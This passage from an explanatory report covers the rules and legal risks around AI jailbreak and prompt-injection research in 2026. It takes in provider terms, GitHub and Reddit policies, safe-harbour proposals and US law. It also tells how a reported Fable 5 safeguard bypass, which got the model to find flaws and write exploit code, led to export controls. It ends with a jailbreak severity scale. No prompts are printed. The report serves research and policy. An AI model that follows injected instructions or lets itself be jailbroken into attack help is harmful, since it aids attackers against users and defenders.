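| A new testing firm | Defense Access at first | Without established credentials, it needs a year's registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent client work |
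| A laboratory in a country that Anthropic considers risky | Possibly nothing | Someone could divert the tools, or the state could compel access to them |
| A researcher testing jailbreaks about weapons | No help with biology questions | The programme loosens only the cybersecurity filters |

The risk for foreign laboratories comes from an earlier edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). That edition also says the company is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. American export law is similar, but it lets a researcher look up her country's group under License Exception ACE.

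A university can apply as an organisation, so Maya's doctoral student might get access through her laboratory without applying alone. It is still unclear whether that access would cover their research, because Anthropic doesn't mention prompt injection or jailbreak research in its descriptions of the three levels.

Some people who could qualify object to the terms. techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a developer's blog post from November, describes how Claude Code found a flaw in his own product and stopped before fixing it. He resented having to hand over identity documents, wait for a decision and let Anthropic keep his data. Anthropic keeps the data to look for misuse, but a researcher who has promised to keep an unfixed flaw secret may not be allowed to let another company keep a copy of it.

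He and Becker both argue that the filters mainly hurt defenders, because serious attackers use models without safeguards. They are partly right, since anyone can download a capable open-weight model and remove its safety training. But the strongest models were much better attackers in Google DeepMind's injection experiment, so keeping criminals away from those models can reduce what they achieve, even if they have others to use. Hugging Face, after its own bad experience, said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

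Hugging Face advised having a capable model ready on one's own machines before an emergency. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, agrees in *The Safety Penalty*, but notes that buying the hardware can take months and that most security teams lack the staff to run it. Talos suggests cheaper options, such as renting machines from a company that adds no filters of its own, or automatically sending refused requests to a smaller model.

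A small model on a laptop may well be enough for Maya's translation, but she needs Fable 5 itself to study how it responds to injections.

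## What do platform rules forbid, and what protects researchers?

To test Fable 5, Maya has to accept Anthropic's terms, which forbid jailbreaking and prompt injection without the company's permission. Other AI providers have similar rules, and X bans attacks on Grok, the chatbot on its site. These rules cover what people do to a model, while sites such as Reddit and the code-sharing site GitHub decide what people may post about it afterwards.

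Only the posting rules regulate publication directly. A ban on testing can still discourage publication, because a researcher who publishes a jailbreak reveals that she broke the provider's terms. The provider can then close the account she needs for her next study.

### Permission to test a model

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users from bypassing its models' guardrails without prior authorisation, and gives jailbreaking and prompt injection as examples. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026 (Anthropic, *2026 Usage Policy update*, 2026). The policy's section on breaking into computers makes an exception for security research on systems that the researcher owns, has permission to test or can test under a bug bounty. The exception applies only to that section. A researcher may therefore use Claude to look for weaknesses in her own server, but she needs Anthropic's permission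 to look for ways past Claude's safeguards.

A less obvious clause in Anthropic's rules on fraud forbids using Claude to circumvent "the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". If Maya asks Claude to write a jailbreak for Grok, she breaks Anthropic's rules as well as those of Grok's maker. Many researchers now use one model to attack another, as Owiredu-Ashley did for *ADVERSA*, so the clause could affect them even if they never try to jailbreak Claude.

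OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users, don't mention jailbreaks by name. They forbid users to bypass "any protective measures or safety mitigations" or to extract ChatGPT's answers automatically, which makes it hard to run a thousand tests on an ordinary account. Users also can't enter anything that needs a government licence for export. If one of Maya's unpublished techniques needed such a licence, she would break the terms by pasting it into ChatGPT.

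xAI, Grok's maker, now publishes its terms under the name SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI (2026) bans "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection", and exempts only members of an official red team and people who have its written consent. An undated xAI agreement with business customers goes further and bars them from using tools to probe or benchmark its services, which on a literal reading would stop a customer from measuring how often Grok resists an attack.

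| Service | What the rules forbid | Who may test anyway | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Bypassing guardrails, including by jailbreaking or prompt injection | People with Anthropic's prior authorisation | Warn, limit, suspend or ban the user |
| ChatGPT | Bypassing protective measures or safety mitigations | The terms name nobody, but OpenAI has a separate safe harbour | Suspend or delete the account, with an appeal to its support team |
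| Grok on its own site and app | Jailbreaking, adversarial prompting and prompt injection | Official red teams and people with written consent | Suspend or delete the account without notice, with an appeal by email |

In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. All five companies prohibited abuse of their platforms, often with clauses about getting past guardrails. Google spread its rules across several documents, which made them the hardest to find. The researchers conclude that the terms would prohibit research on breaking guardrails, even when its purpose is to find weaknesses.

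That is slightly too strong, because a company can authorise such research. But permission is of little use if researchers can't find out how to request it. OpenAI, for example, required approval for national security uses, and Davidson and colleagues found no link for requesting it. They want providers to add a standard clause permitting genuine research with ethical oversight, similar to existing academic licences for commercial software and datasets. They studied only the wording of the terms and interviewed no affected researchers, so they can't tell how much research the terms have prevented. Jailbreak papers keep appearing, which suggests that companies often tolerate research that their terms forbid.

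Some terms could be read as restricting publication. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) require the company's permission to use its name or Grok's output. Read literally, this could cover a paper that quotes Grok's answer to a jailbreak. The clause refers to the company's brand guidelines, so its drafters were probably thinking of advertisements, but a cautious university lawyer might not rely on that. SpaceXSI also requires users to cover its costs if someone sues it over their use of Grok. OpenAI requires this only of businesses and other organisations.

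These contracts bind a researcher only if she has validly agreed to them. The legal blogger Goldman (2026), in *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases*, describes an "embarrassing" loss in Skaggs, a case about whether a user had accepted Grok's terms. A researcher in the same position might have a defence if the company sued her for breach of contract, but she could still lose her account, since SpaceXSI reserves the right to withdraw its service for almost any reason.

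### Attacking Grok in public

People who use Grok on X are bound by X's terms, not SpaceXSI's. X changed its terms on 15 January 2026. Its summary, *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), mentions only "additional prohibitions against interfering with the services" and users' responsibility for their prompts and the resulting outputs. PiunikaWeb reports that the new text names jailbreaking, prompt engineering and prompt injection when people use them to override safety controls. That condition is important because "prompt engineering" normally means wording a request well.

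X updated its terms again on 9 October. The list of changes in X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) doesn't mention jailbreaking, so the ban presumably still applies. X added that users are responsible for features that act on their behalf, which could matter to someone testing whether an injection can take over such a feature.

A researcher who breaks X's rule risks losing both access to a model and an account she may use to tell people about her work. The rule can apply to a post itself, since people often ask Grok questions in public replies. If Maya posts a jailbreak for ChatGPT on X, she isn't overriding any of X's safety controls, but if she posts the same text as a request to Grok, she is both publishing a jailbreak and attempting one. Written consent from SpaceXSI might not protect her, because X's terms are a separate contract.

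### GitHub's exception for dual-use research

GitHub wrote its unusually clear rules about posting attack code after a dispute. In March 2021, criminals were breaking into organisations through flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server. A researcher posted a demonstration exploit on GitHub, which removed it. Security researchers objected, and the decision looked worse because Microsoft owns GitHub.

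GitHub published a draft policy in late April and asked for comments, according to The Hacker News (2021). Some researchers thought its definition of harm was broad enough to let GitHub remove more research than before. GitHub accepted the criticism and adopted a narrower version on 4 June. GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) says GitHub explicitly permitted dual-use research in the final text because readers could have taken the earlier wording as hostile to it.

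Under its current policy, GitHub assumes that people who post research on vulnerabilities, malware and exploits mean well, but it forbids them to use the site to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, such as downtime or data loss. If criminals abuse a research project very widely and use GitHub to deliver the attack, GitHub may restrict that copy of the project. It usually requires visitors to log in, and removes the material only as a last resort. Restrictions are temporary where feasible, and owners can appeal.

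The policy might not have kept the Exchange exploit freely available, since criminals were attacking Exchange servers at the time. But GitHub would have had to consider whether the criminals were using its site to deliver the attack, and it would normally have tried requiring a login before deleting the exploit. The policy also lets GitHub respond to an actual attack, so its staff don't have to guess what readers might do with a file.

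GitHub doesn't regard npm, a registry of ready-made JavaScript code, as a place for research, because programmers mostly install and run what they find there. An exploit that is acceptable in a project meant for study may therefore be unacceptable in an npm package.

This distinction is harder to draw for prompt injection, which didn't have a name when GitHub wrote the policy. A person can safely study a file of injections, but a coding agent that reads it might follow them. GitHub recommends labeling harmful material in a project's README, which will warn people but may do little to protect an agent. Putting the examples in a password-protected archive, as malware researchers often do, could reduce the risk.

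Jailbreaks fit GitHub's exploit policy more easily. A prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon doesn't cause downtime, data loss or any of the other technical harms that GitHub lists, so the policy gives GitHub little reason to remove it. The chatbot's answer could still break other rules or laws. GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) proposed a similar approach to software for making fake images of real people, allowing dual-use projects and banning actively harmful ones.

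### Reddit's ban on a jailbreaking forum

Reddit gave much less explanation when it banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak in December 2025. The forum had more than 229,000 users, who looked for ways around AI safety filters. PiunikaWeb reports that Reddit gave no warning and that its notice cited Rule 8, which usually covers interference with the normal use of Reddit.

Rule 8 isn't specifically about jailbreaks, and the notice didn't explain how the forum had broken it. Some people speculated, without evidence, that Reddit acted because jailbreak prompts might disrupt its deals to share data with companies such as OpenAI. PiunikaWeb also suggests that Reddit, X and GitHub were coordinating to stop jailbreaking, but it bases this mainly on timing and doesn't identify any project that GitHub removed. Ackles and Whitson studied a jailbreak whose maker distributes it on both GitHub and Reddit, so neither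 site seems to ban jailbreaks completely.

Reddit could have had a good reason for the ban, such as attacks by the forum's members on Reddit's own systems. Without an explanation, researchers can't tell whether they may post a redacted jailbreak elsewhere on the site. The ban may also have made jailbreaks harder for defenders to follow, because many of the forum's members moved to servers on the chat service Discord, where outsiders can't always read the posts.

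### The 2024 safe harbour proposal

Researchers had asked AI companies for protection in March 2024, well over a year before Reddit's ban and X's new terms. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research. They kept most of the details private to protect the people involved, but they did describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author who had investigated whether Midjourney's image generator plagiarised other people's pictures. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without giving a reason. Such suspensions can quickly cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and Midjourney also made it difficult to open new accounts by blocking credit cards and email addresses.

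Longpre and colleagues also described subtler effects. Some researchers shared their findings only with close contacts, and others had a reason to study mild attacks instead of dangerous ones. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence leaves out anyone the rules had deterred completely, because it came from informal discussions with people who had chosen to do the research.

The paper proposed that companies make two promises. One was a legal safe harbour, under which a company would not sue people for good-faith research. It would treat their testing as authorised under computer crime law and waive the parts of its terms that forbid it. If somebody else sued them, the company would say publicly that they had acted in good faith.

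Under a technical safe harbour, a company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would offer timely, independent review of research proposals and a transparent appeals process, and it would reinstate anyone it had wrongly suspended. It also couldn't use the risk of embarrassing results as a reason to restrict a study.

Both promises would cover any model behaviour that the company's usage policy prohibits, including the jailbreaks that ordinary security programmes reject. In return, researchers would have to obey the law, avoid other people's data, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

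Longpre and colleagues say the protection would depend on what people did, which a court could examine afterwards. A company might object that any criminal it catches could claim to be a researcher, but someone who found a jailbreak, used it for fraud and never reported it wouldn't qualify.

This answer is more convincing for lawsuits than for account suspensions. A company normally knows a lot about someone's conduct before it sues, but its monitoring system may suspend an account halfway through a test, when the researcher has nothing to report yet and her prompts look exactly like a criminal's. The paper suggests that universities or non-profit organisations could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, researchers could appeal suspensions, ideally to an independent reviewer.

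Longpre and colleagues consider it most important that companies don't have sole power to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. Anthropic and Meta both reserved that power in 2024. Under such a policy, a researcher whose findings embarrassed a company would depend on that company to judge her good faith.

### What companies have adopted

Before the paper came out, OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought the limits remained unclear.

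Anthropic now authorises some testing in advance, through its HackerOne programme for jailbreaks related to hacking and its bounty for jailbreaks related to weapons. Other jailbreak research needs permission under its Usage Policy. SpaceXSI requires written consent and has full discretion over whether to give it.

Companies have made less progress on protecting accounts. OpenAI and SpaceXSI let users appeal, but neither company promises in its terms that appeals will get an independent review or that good-faith researchers will get their accounts back. Anthropic forbids people to get around a ban by using another account, so a researcher it suspends by mistake can't register again to finish her study.

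In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that companies can adopt. According to CyberScoop, it is also meant to protect people who study AI safety and unintended model behaviour. Companies could use it instead of drafting their own promises, and researchers wouldn't have to interpret a different one for each company. But HackerOne can't authorize attacks on another company's model, so the promise protects researchers only if the company that runs the model adopts it.

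People may also disagree about what good faith means. HackerOne's guidance for its general safe harbour excludes research done for extortion, advises people to ask before doing anything borderline, and says common security practice should settle disagreements. Security researchers have had decades to develop such practices, but jailbreak researchers still disagree about whether to publish prompts. An independent person to settle disputes would be more useful to them than a reference to common practice.

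### Protection under American law

A company's promise can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, covers unauthorised access to a computer and allows civil lawsuits. In 2022, the US Justice Department announced that it would not charge people under the Act for good-faith security research. Longpre and colleagues quote the department's definition, which requires people to access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, try to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to promote security or safety.

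An injection that steals a user's email fits this definition well if the researcher uses her own test account. A jailbreak fits less clearly, because it may not be a "security flaw". Vendors have made it harder to argue that it is one by excluding jailbreaks from their security programmes. HackerOne has asked the department to extend its protection to AI research (Cohen and Sherrets, *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*).

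The policy also has limits for every kind of research. The department can change it without a vote in Congress, and it doesn't stop companies from suing or foreign governments from prosecuting. Some tests are illegal whatever the motive. In many places, for instance, a researcher could commit a crime by getting an image generator to produce child sexual abuse material, even to prove that its filter fails.

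Copyright law creates a separate risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and in the 2024 round researchers requested one for testing the trustworthiness of AI systems, including whether models produce biased or sexually explicit material.

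The Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against the proposed exemption for AI security research. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* quotes her view that the problems came from "third-party control of online platforms", not from section 1201. The Librarian of Congress adopted all her recommendations, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that Suzy Wilson, a Copyright Office official, said the decision was not a judgement on the research itself.

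Researchers were denied the exemption, but the Copyright Office's reasoning helps them a little. If account bans and terms of service are the real obstacles, a company will find it harder to argue that section 1201 forbids jailbreaking. The office didn't declare jailbreaking lawful, though, and a court could disagree with its reasoning. Perlmutter suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to deal with the problem. Four months earlier, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) pointed out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but had done nothing similar for AI safety research.

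There is less evidence to support the fear of lawsuits than the fear of suspension. Longpre and colleagues note that OpenAI accused the New York Times of hacking when the newspaper tested OpenAI's model for a copyright case, but OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit the newspaper had brought. According to Masnick and Bode, xAI sued a Grok user in July 2026, but that dispute was over child sexual abuse material and had nothing to do with research. Even a small risk of being sued can still deter a student who couldn't afford a lawyer.

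### Maya breaks ChatGPT's terms

Suppose Maya finds a prompt that gets ChatGPT to write convincing scam emails in the name of a bank. She uses her own account, doesn't ask OpenAI's permission and doesn't send the emails to anyone. She asks Claude to help improve the prompt, reports it to OpenAI and waits 90 days. She then publishes a blog post that leaves out the prompt and the emails, and posts her testing code on GitHub.

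| Step | Main risk | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| She tests prompts on ChatGPT | OpenAI could suspend her for bypassing its safety measures | OpenAI's safe harbour, if it covers her work; the Justice Department's policy, if the jailbreak counts as a security flaw |
| She asks Claude to improve the prompt | Anthropic could suspend her for trying to get past another service's guardrails | Probably none, unless Anthropic has authorised it |
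| She reports the jailbreak | She identifies herself as someone who broke the terms | The report is evidence of good faith |
| OpenAI suspends her account | She can't check whether a fix works | An appeal to OpenAI's support team |
| She publishes the redacted account | OpenAI could still act against her over the tests | OpenAI's ban on bypassing safeguards doesn't cover describing a jailbreak |
| She posts the testing code | Criminals could use it in an attack | GitHub's exception for dual-use research, with an appeal if GitHub restricts the code |

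OpenAI can promise not to punish Maya for attacking ChatGPT, but it can't waive Anthropic's terms, which cover her use of Claude. A researcher who uses several models may need permission from each provider, including those whose models she isn't testing.

Her report to OpenAI probably protects her more than the redactions do. OpenAI invites people acting in good faith to report flaws, and the Justice Department's definition of good faith depends on how researchers use what they learn. If OpenAI suspends her before she reports anything, she will have to prove her intentions some other way. A dated research plan, approval from a university ethics committee and a record showing that she used only test accounts would help.

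Redacting the scam prompt makes it harder to copy, which protects the public more than it protects the researcher. Redaction doesn't undo her breach of OpenAI's terms, and it wouldn't release her from a confidentiality agreement if she had reported the jailbreak through a private bounty.

She could avoid most of these risks by writing to OpenAI before she starts, but only if someone there replies. She could also run an open-weight model on her own computer, where no company can suspend her account. Longpre and colleagues found that many researchers had chosen Meta's Llama models for this reason. But a jailbreak that works on Llama may not work on ChatGPT, so she might learn nothing about the system that puts the bank's customers at risk.

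## What happened when the US government answered a jailbreak with export controls?

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department responded to a report of a Fable 5 jailbreak by telling Anthropic that it needed a licence before it could let foreign nationals use the model. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched the model off worldwide for almost three weeks.

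### From release to return

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to anyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use AI to find and fix software flaws. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the launch several times and met no objection.

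On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got past the safeguards. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the warning came from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and that it was unclear whether the government had asked for the tests. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

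The two sides describe Friday differently. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed the controls when he refused. A source at Anthropic said officials called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and didn't explain the threat. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

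| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon warns officials about a bypass |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department sends its order, and Anthropic disables both models |
| 14 June | More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts ask the government to lift the controls |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department |
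| 23 June | An Anthropic customer sues the government |
| 26 June | The department lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the remaining controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The letter of 26 June said that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter allowed access to Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, but Fable 5 stayed offline. After the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

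By then Anthropic had trained the new classifier, which blocks the reported technique but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, set aside computing power for government testing, and notify officials of significant jailbreaks.

### The letter's legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS can send to require one company to get a licence for exports that the general rules allow without one. Such letters are confidential, but Bloomberg published this one four days later. The letter covered exports of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026)).

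The letter cited two powers. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second power before (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)).

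In the letter, officials cited the risk that foreign spies might get the models, while in public they talked about the jailbreak. These reasons are consistent if a foreign agency could use the jailbreak to get hacking help from Fable 5. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of having already done so, but Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

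In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call." He said such evaluations were the job of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. The State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the decision, and Kessler said they didn't have to (S&P Global (2026)).

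Lawyers doubted that the department had the authority. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that BIS had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. BIS had also said in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS doesn't already have it. Section 744.22 also concerns particular countries, but the letter applied equally to a hospital in Canada.

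*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, examines whether using a model counts as exporting it. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, architecture or code. The government could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is known as distillation. But US rules don't treat giving a foreign national a compiled program as a deemed export, even though an engineer can reconstruct source code from it with enough work, so it is hard to see why the possibility of copying should matter more for a chatbot.

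The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exclusion for published software. That argument looks weaker, and it conflicts with the first, because if users never received the software, Anthropic hadn't published it.

The customer that sued, Legion LegalTech, has employees in Canada and argued that the order exceeded the government's powers. Four members of Congress had already asked Lutnick for his evidence, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). They asked whether other public models had the same abilities, whether the department had skipped a required public notice, and what would persuade it to lift the controls.

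### What the bypass showed

According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers used prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Fortune (2026) reports that officials maintained this unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. One official told Axios that other models on the market posed no similar threat because none had reached the level of Mythos.

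Anthropic tested weaker models on the same flaws, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found them. Every model it tested, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos.

Anthropic looked at what the jailbreak had produced, while officials worried about the model it gave access to. Even if the output was minor, the jailbreak had still bypassed the model's safeguards. The risk depends on whether the same prompts would have led Fable 5 to flaws that weaker models miss, but Anthropic's published comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report.

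*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says officials had heard that researchers at several companies besides Amazon had broken the safeguards. Anthropic said on 12 June that everything disclosed to it so far was benign or minor, but officials may have seen findings that the company hadn't.

Katie Moussouris read Amazon's unpublished report after Anthropic shared it with her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the code contained flaws that were already public or planted by the researchers, who got the model to do the repair and testing work that defenders do every day. She didn't think this was a bypass, and predicted that any attempt to block it would make the model worse at defence.

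Anthropic blocked the jailbreak with a new classifier, which also got in the way of ordinary coding. Moussouris wrote in July that this was exactly what she had warned about (Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*). Anthropic didn't say how many more harmless requests the classifier was flagging, so outsiders can't tell how much it hindered defenders.

Anthropic had a lot to gain from a mild reading of the report, because its newest product was offline and it had confidentially filed to go public. It also chose Moussouris to read it. She is well qualified and has ties to the government too, as a member of a Commerce Department advisory committee. But she said she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read the report. Her colleagues who signed the open letter hadn't, and Amazon wouldn't discuss it.

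Amazon didn't release the flawed code, so outsiders couldn't check the claim that would have been easiest to check. It could have released the code without the prompts at very little risk, since the flaws were either already public or existed only in code written for the test. Anyone could then have given the code to Haiku or Kimi. That wouldn't have shown what the prompts could do with harder code, which only someone with the prompts and access to Fable 5 could have tested.

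### The same four problems as in 2013

Moussouris had seen something similar before, because she served on the US technical delegation that renegotiated the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software.

| | Intrusion software, 2013 to 2022 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What governments controlled | Tools and know-how for making or directing intrusion software, from any exporter | Two models from one company, including remote access to them |
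| Foreign nationals | The 2015 American draft required a licence to share controlled technology with them inside the United States; ACE later removed most of this | Anthropic needed a licence to give access to any of them, anywhere, including its own staff |
| Exception for defenders | The 2015 draft had none for permanently confidential explanations; the 2017 text excluded technology shared for disclosure and incident response | None at first; after two weeks, named organisations could use Mythos 5 |
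| How the rule changed | Public comments and talks between governments, with four years to the new text and over eight to the final American rule | Private talks between the company and officials, which took 18 days |

Both sets of controls applied to things that defenders also use, and neither covered the attack itself. Wassenaar's members left exploits off their list, and Lutnick's letter didn't mention publishing jailbreaks. BIS never put its 2015 draft into force, but in June 2026 Glasswing partners immediately lost a tool they were using to repair software. Nobody seems to have counted the flaws that went unrepaired as a result.

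In 2015, Bratus feared that talking to his graduate students would become a deemed export. Anthropic's foreign employees were worse off in June, when the order stopped them from using their own company's models. US citizens and permanent residents don't legally count as foreign persons, but Anthropic couldn't check who qualified, so everyone lost access to Fable 5, including a hospital's security team in Ohio.

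The 2017 text exempts anyone who explains a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, without requiring them to ask permission first. The June 2026 exception covered only defenders on a list. A list is easier to enforce and suits a model that the government thinks is dangerous in the wrong hands, but it leaves out any independent researcher whom nobody thought to include. The organisations on the June 2026 list regained access only to Mythos 5.

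Anthropic's users were better off with a process that took 18 days than one that took eight years, but the slower process produced a text that Maya, the researcher in Boston, can read before she sends an email. Lutnick, by contrast, approved Fable 5 without publishing a standard that other companies could use to judge which jailbreak might lead to another letter. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process in the president's June executive order. At the same hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the government was making major policy through private letters.

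Moussouris concludes from both episodes that overly strict controls on dual-use technology weaken the side that imposes them. She thinks the 2026 order harmed defenders, as the 2013 wording had threatened to, while attackers kept using foreign and open-weight models. She also cites the 1990s, when the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and companies therefore shipped browsers with weak encryption, which attackers exploited.

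The encryption example fits the new classifier better than the suspension, because with both encryption and the classifier, a company weakened a product for ordinary users to satisfy the government. It is a weaker argument against controlling Mythos 5 at all. Encryption mainly protects its users, whereas Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Moussouris also expects many foreign and open-weight models to catch up within months. If she is right, keeping Mythos 5 from attackers would still give defenders those months, provided they could use it in the meantime.

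### What the order did to a finder's incentives

The order applied to Anthropic, not to the people who had found the bypass. Amazon's researchers didn't need a licence for their report. Publishing the prompts in a blog post would not have exported the model, and American export rules don't restrict published material. The events of June 2026 therefore didn't change what export law allows jailbreak researchers to publish.

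It did change what might happen afterwards. Suppose Maya finds a small bypass in Fable 5, about as serious as Moussouris thought Amazon's was. If she reports it to Anthropic, the company may tell officials, as it has promised to do for significant jailbreaks. She can't predict whether officials will consider hers significant. If they do, and respond as they did in June, she could lose the model she studies, and her Brazilian student would be among the people the order was aimed at. Publishing the bypass on her blog wouldn't avoid this, since officials can read it there. The safest course for her own work might be to tell nobody and move to an open-weight model, which would be a chilling effect from a rule that doesn't apply to her.

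A finder with better connections has the opposite incentive. When Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak, he got an automated reply, whereas Amazon got a response from the White House within a day. A large company that wants a safeguard repaired quickly now knows to contact the White House, as does one that wants a competitor's model taken off the market. Nothing suggests that Amazon wanted that, and as an investor it stood to lose money. But vendors have a new reason to be suspicious of jailbreak reports from rivals.

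Vendors now have more reason to want to hear about a jailbreak before the government does. Anthropic said it would set up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and it opened the HackerOne programme that lets finders publish once they have agreed the timing. These changes are good for researchers, but for the same reason a company could also seek confidentiality agreements or tell officials less. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned in Nolan's article that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government.

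This argument is based on incentives, and no researcher seems to have said publicly that she withheld a jailbreak because of the June order. How much the order deters people probably depends on how well they can predict the government's reaction. Someone with a minor finding would have little to fear if officials acted only on serious ones and explained how they judged seriousness.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

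In June, there was no agreed way to tell the difference. Every model has jailbreaks, so the existence of one can't be the test. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, describes a proof Apostol Vassilev published that month that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. Vassilev works for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is part of the Commerce Department.

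Anthropic calls its draft scale for hacking jailbreaks, which it published after Fable 5 returned, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS. It borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Scanners or weaker models can do the same | It gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts |
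| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it work for? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work is it to turn the technique into an attack? | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

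The sum of the four scores gives one of five levels: None (CJS-0), Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2), High (CJS-3) or Critical (CJS-4). Anthropic may raise this level but not lower it. It might raise the level if the jailbreak has already revealed a dangerous flaw in widely used software, if no repair is likely soon, or if an attacker could combine the jailbreak with another open finding. A jailbreak with a capability gain of zero is CJS-0 regardless of its other scores.

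Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives an example from each end of the scale. A public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, while getting a model to produce an SQL injection example found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

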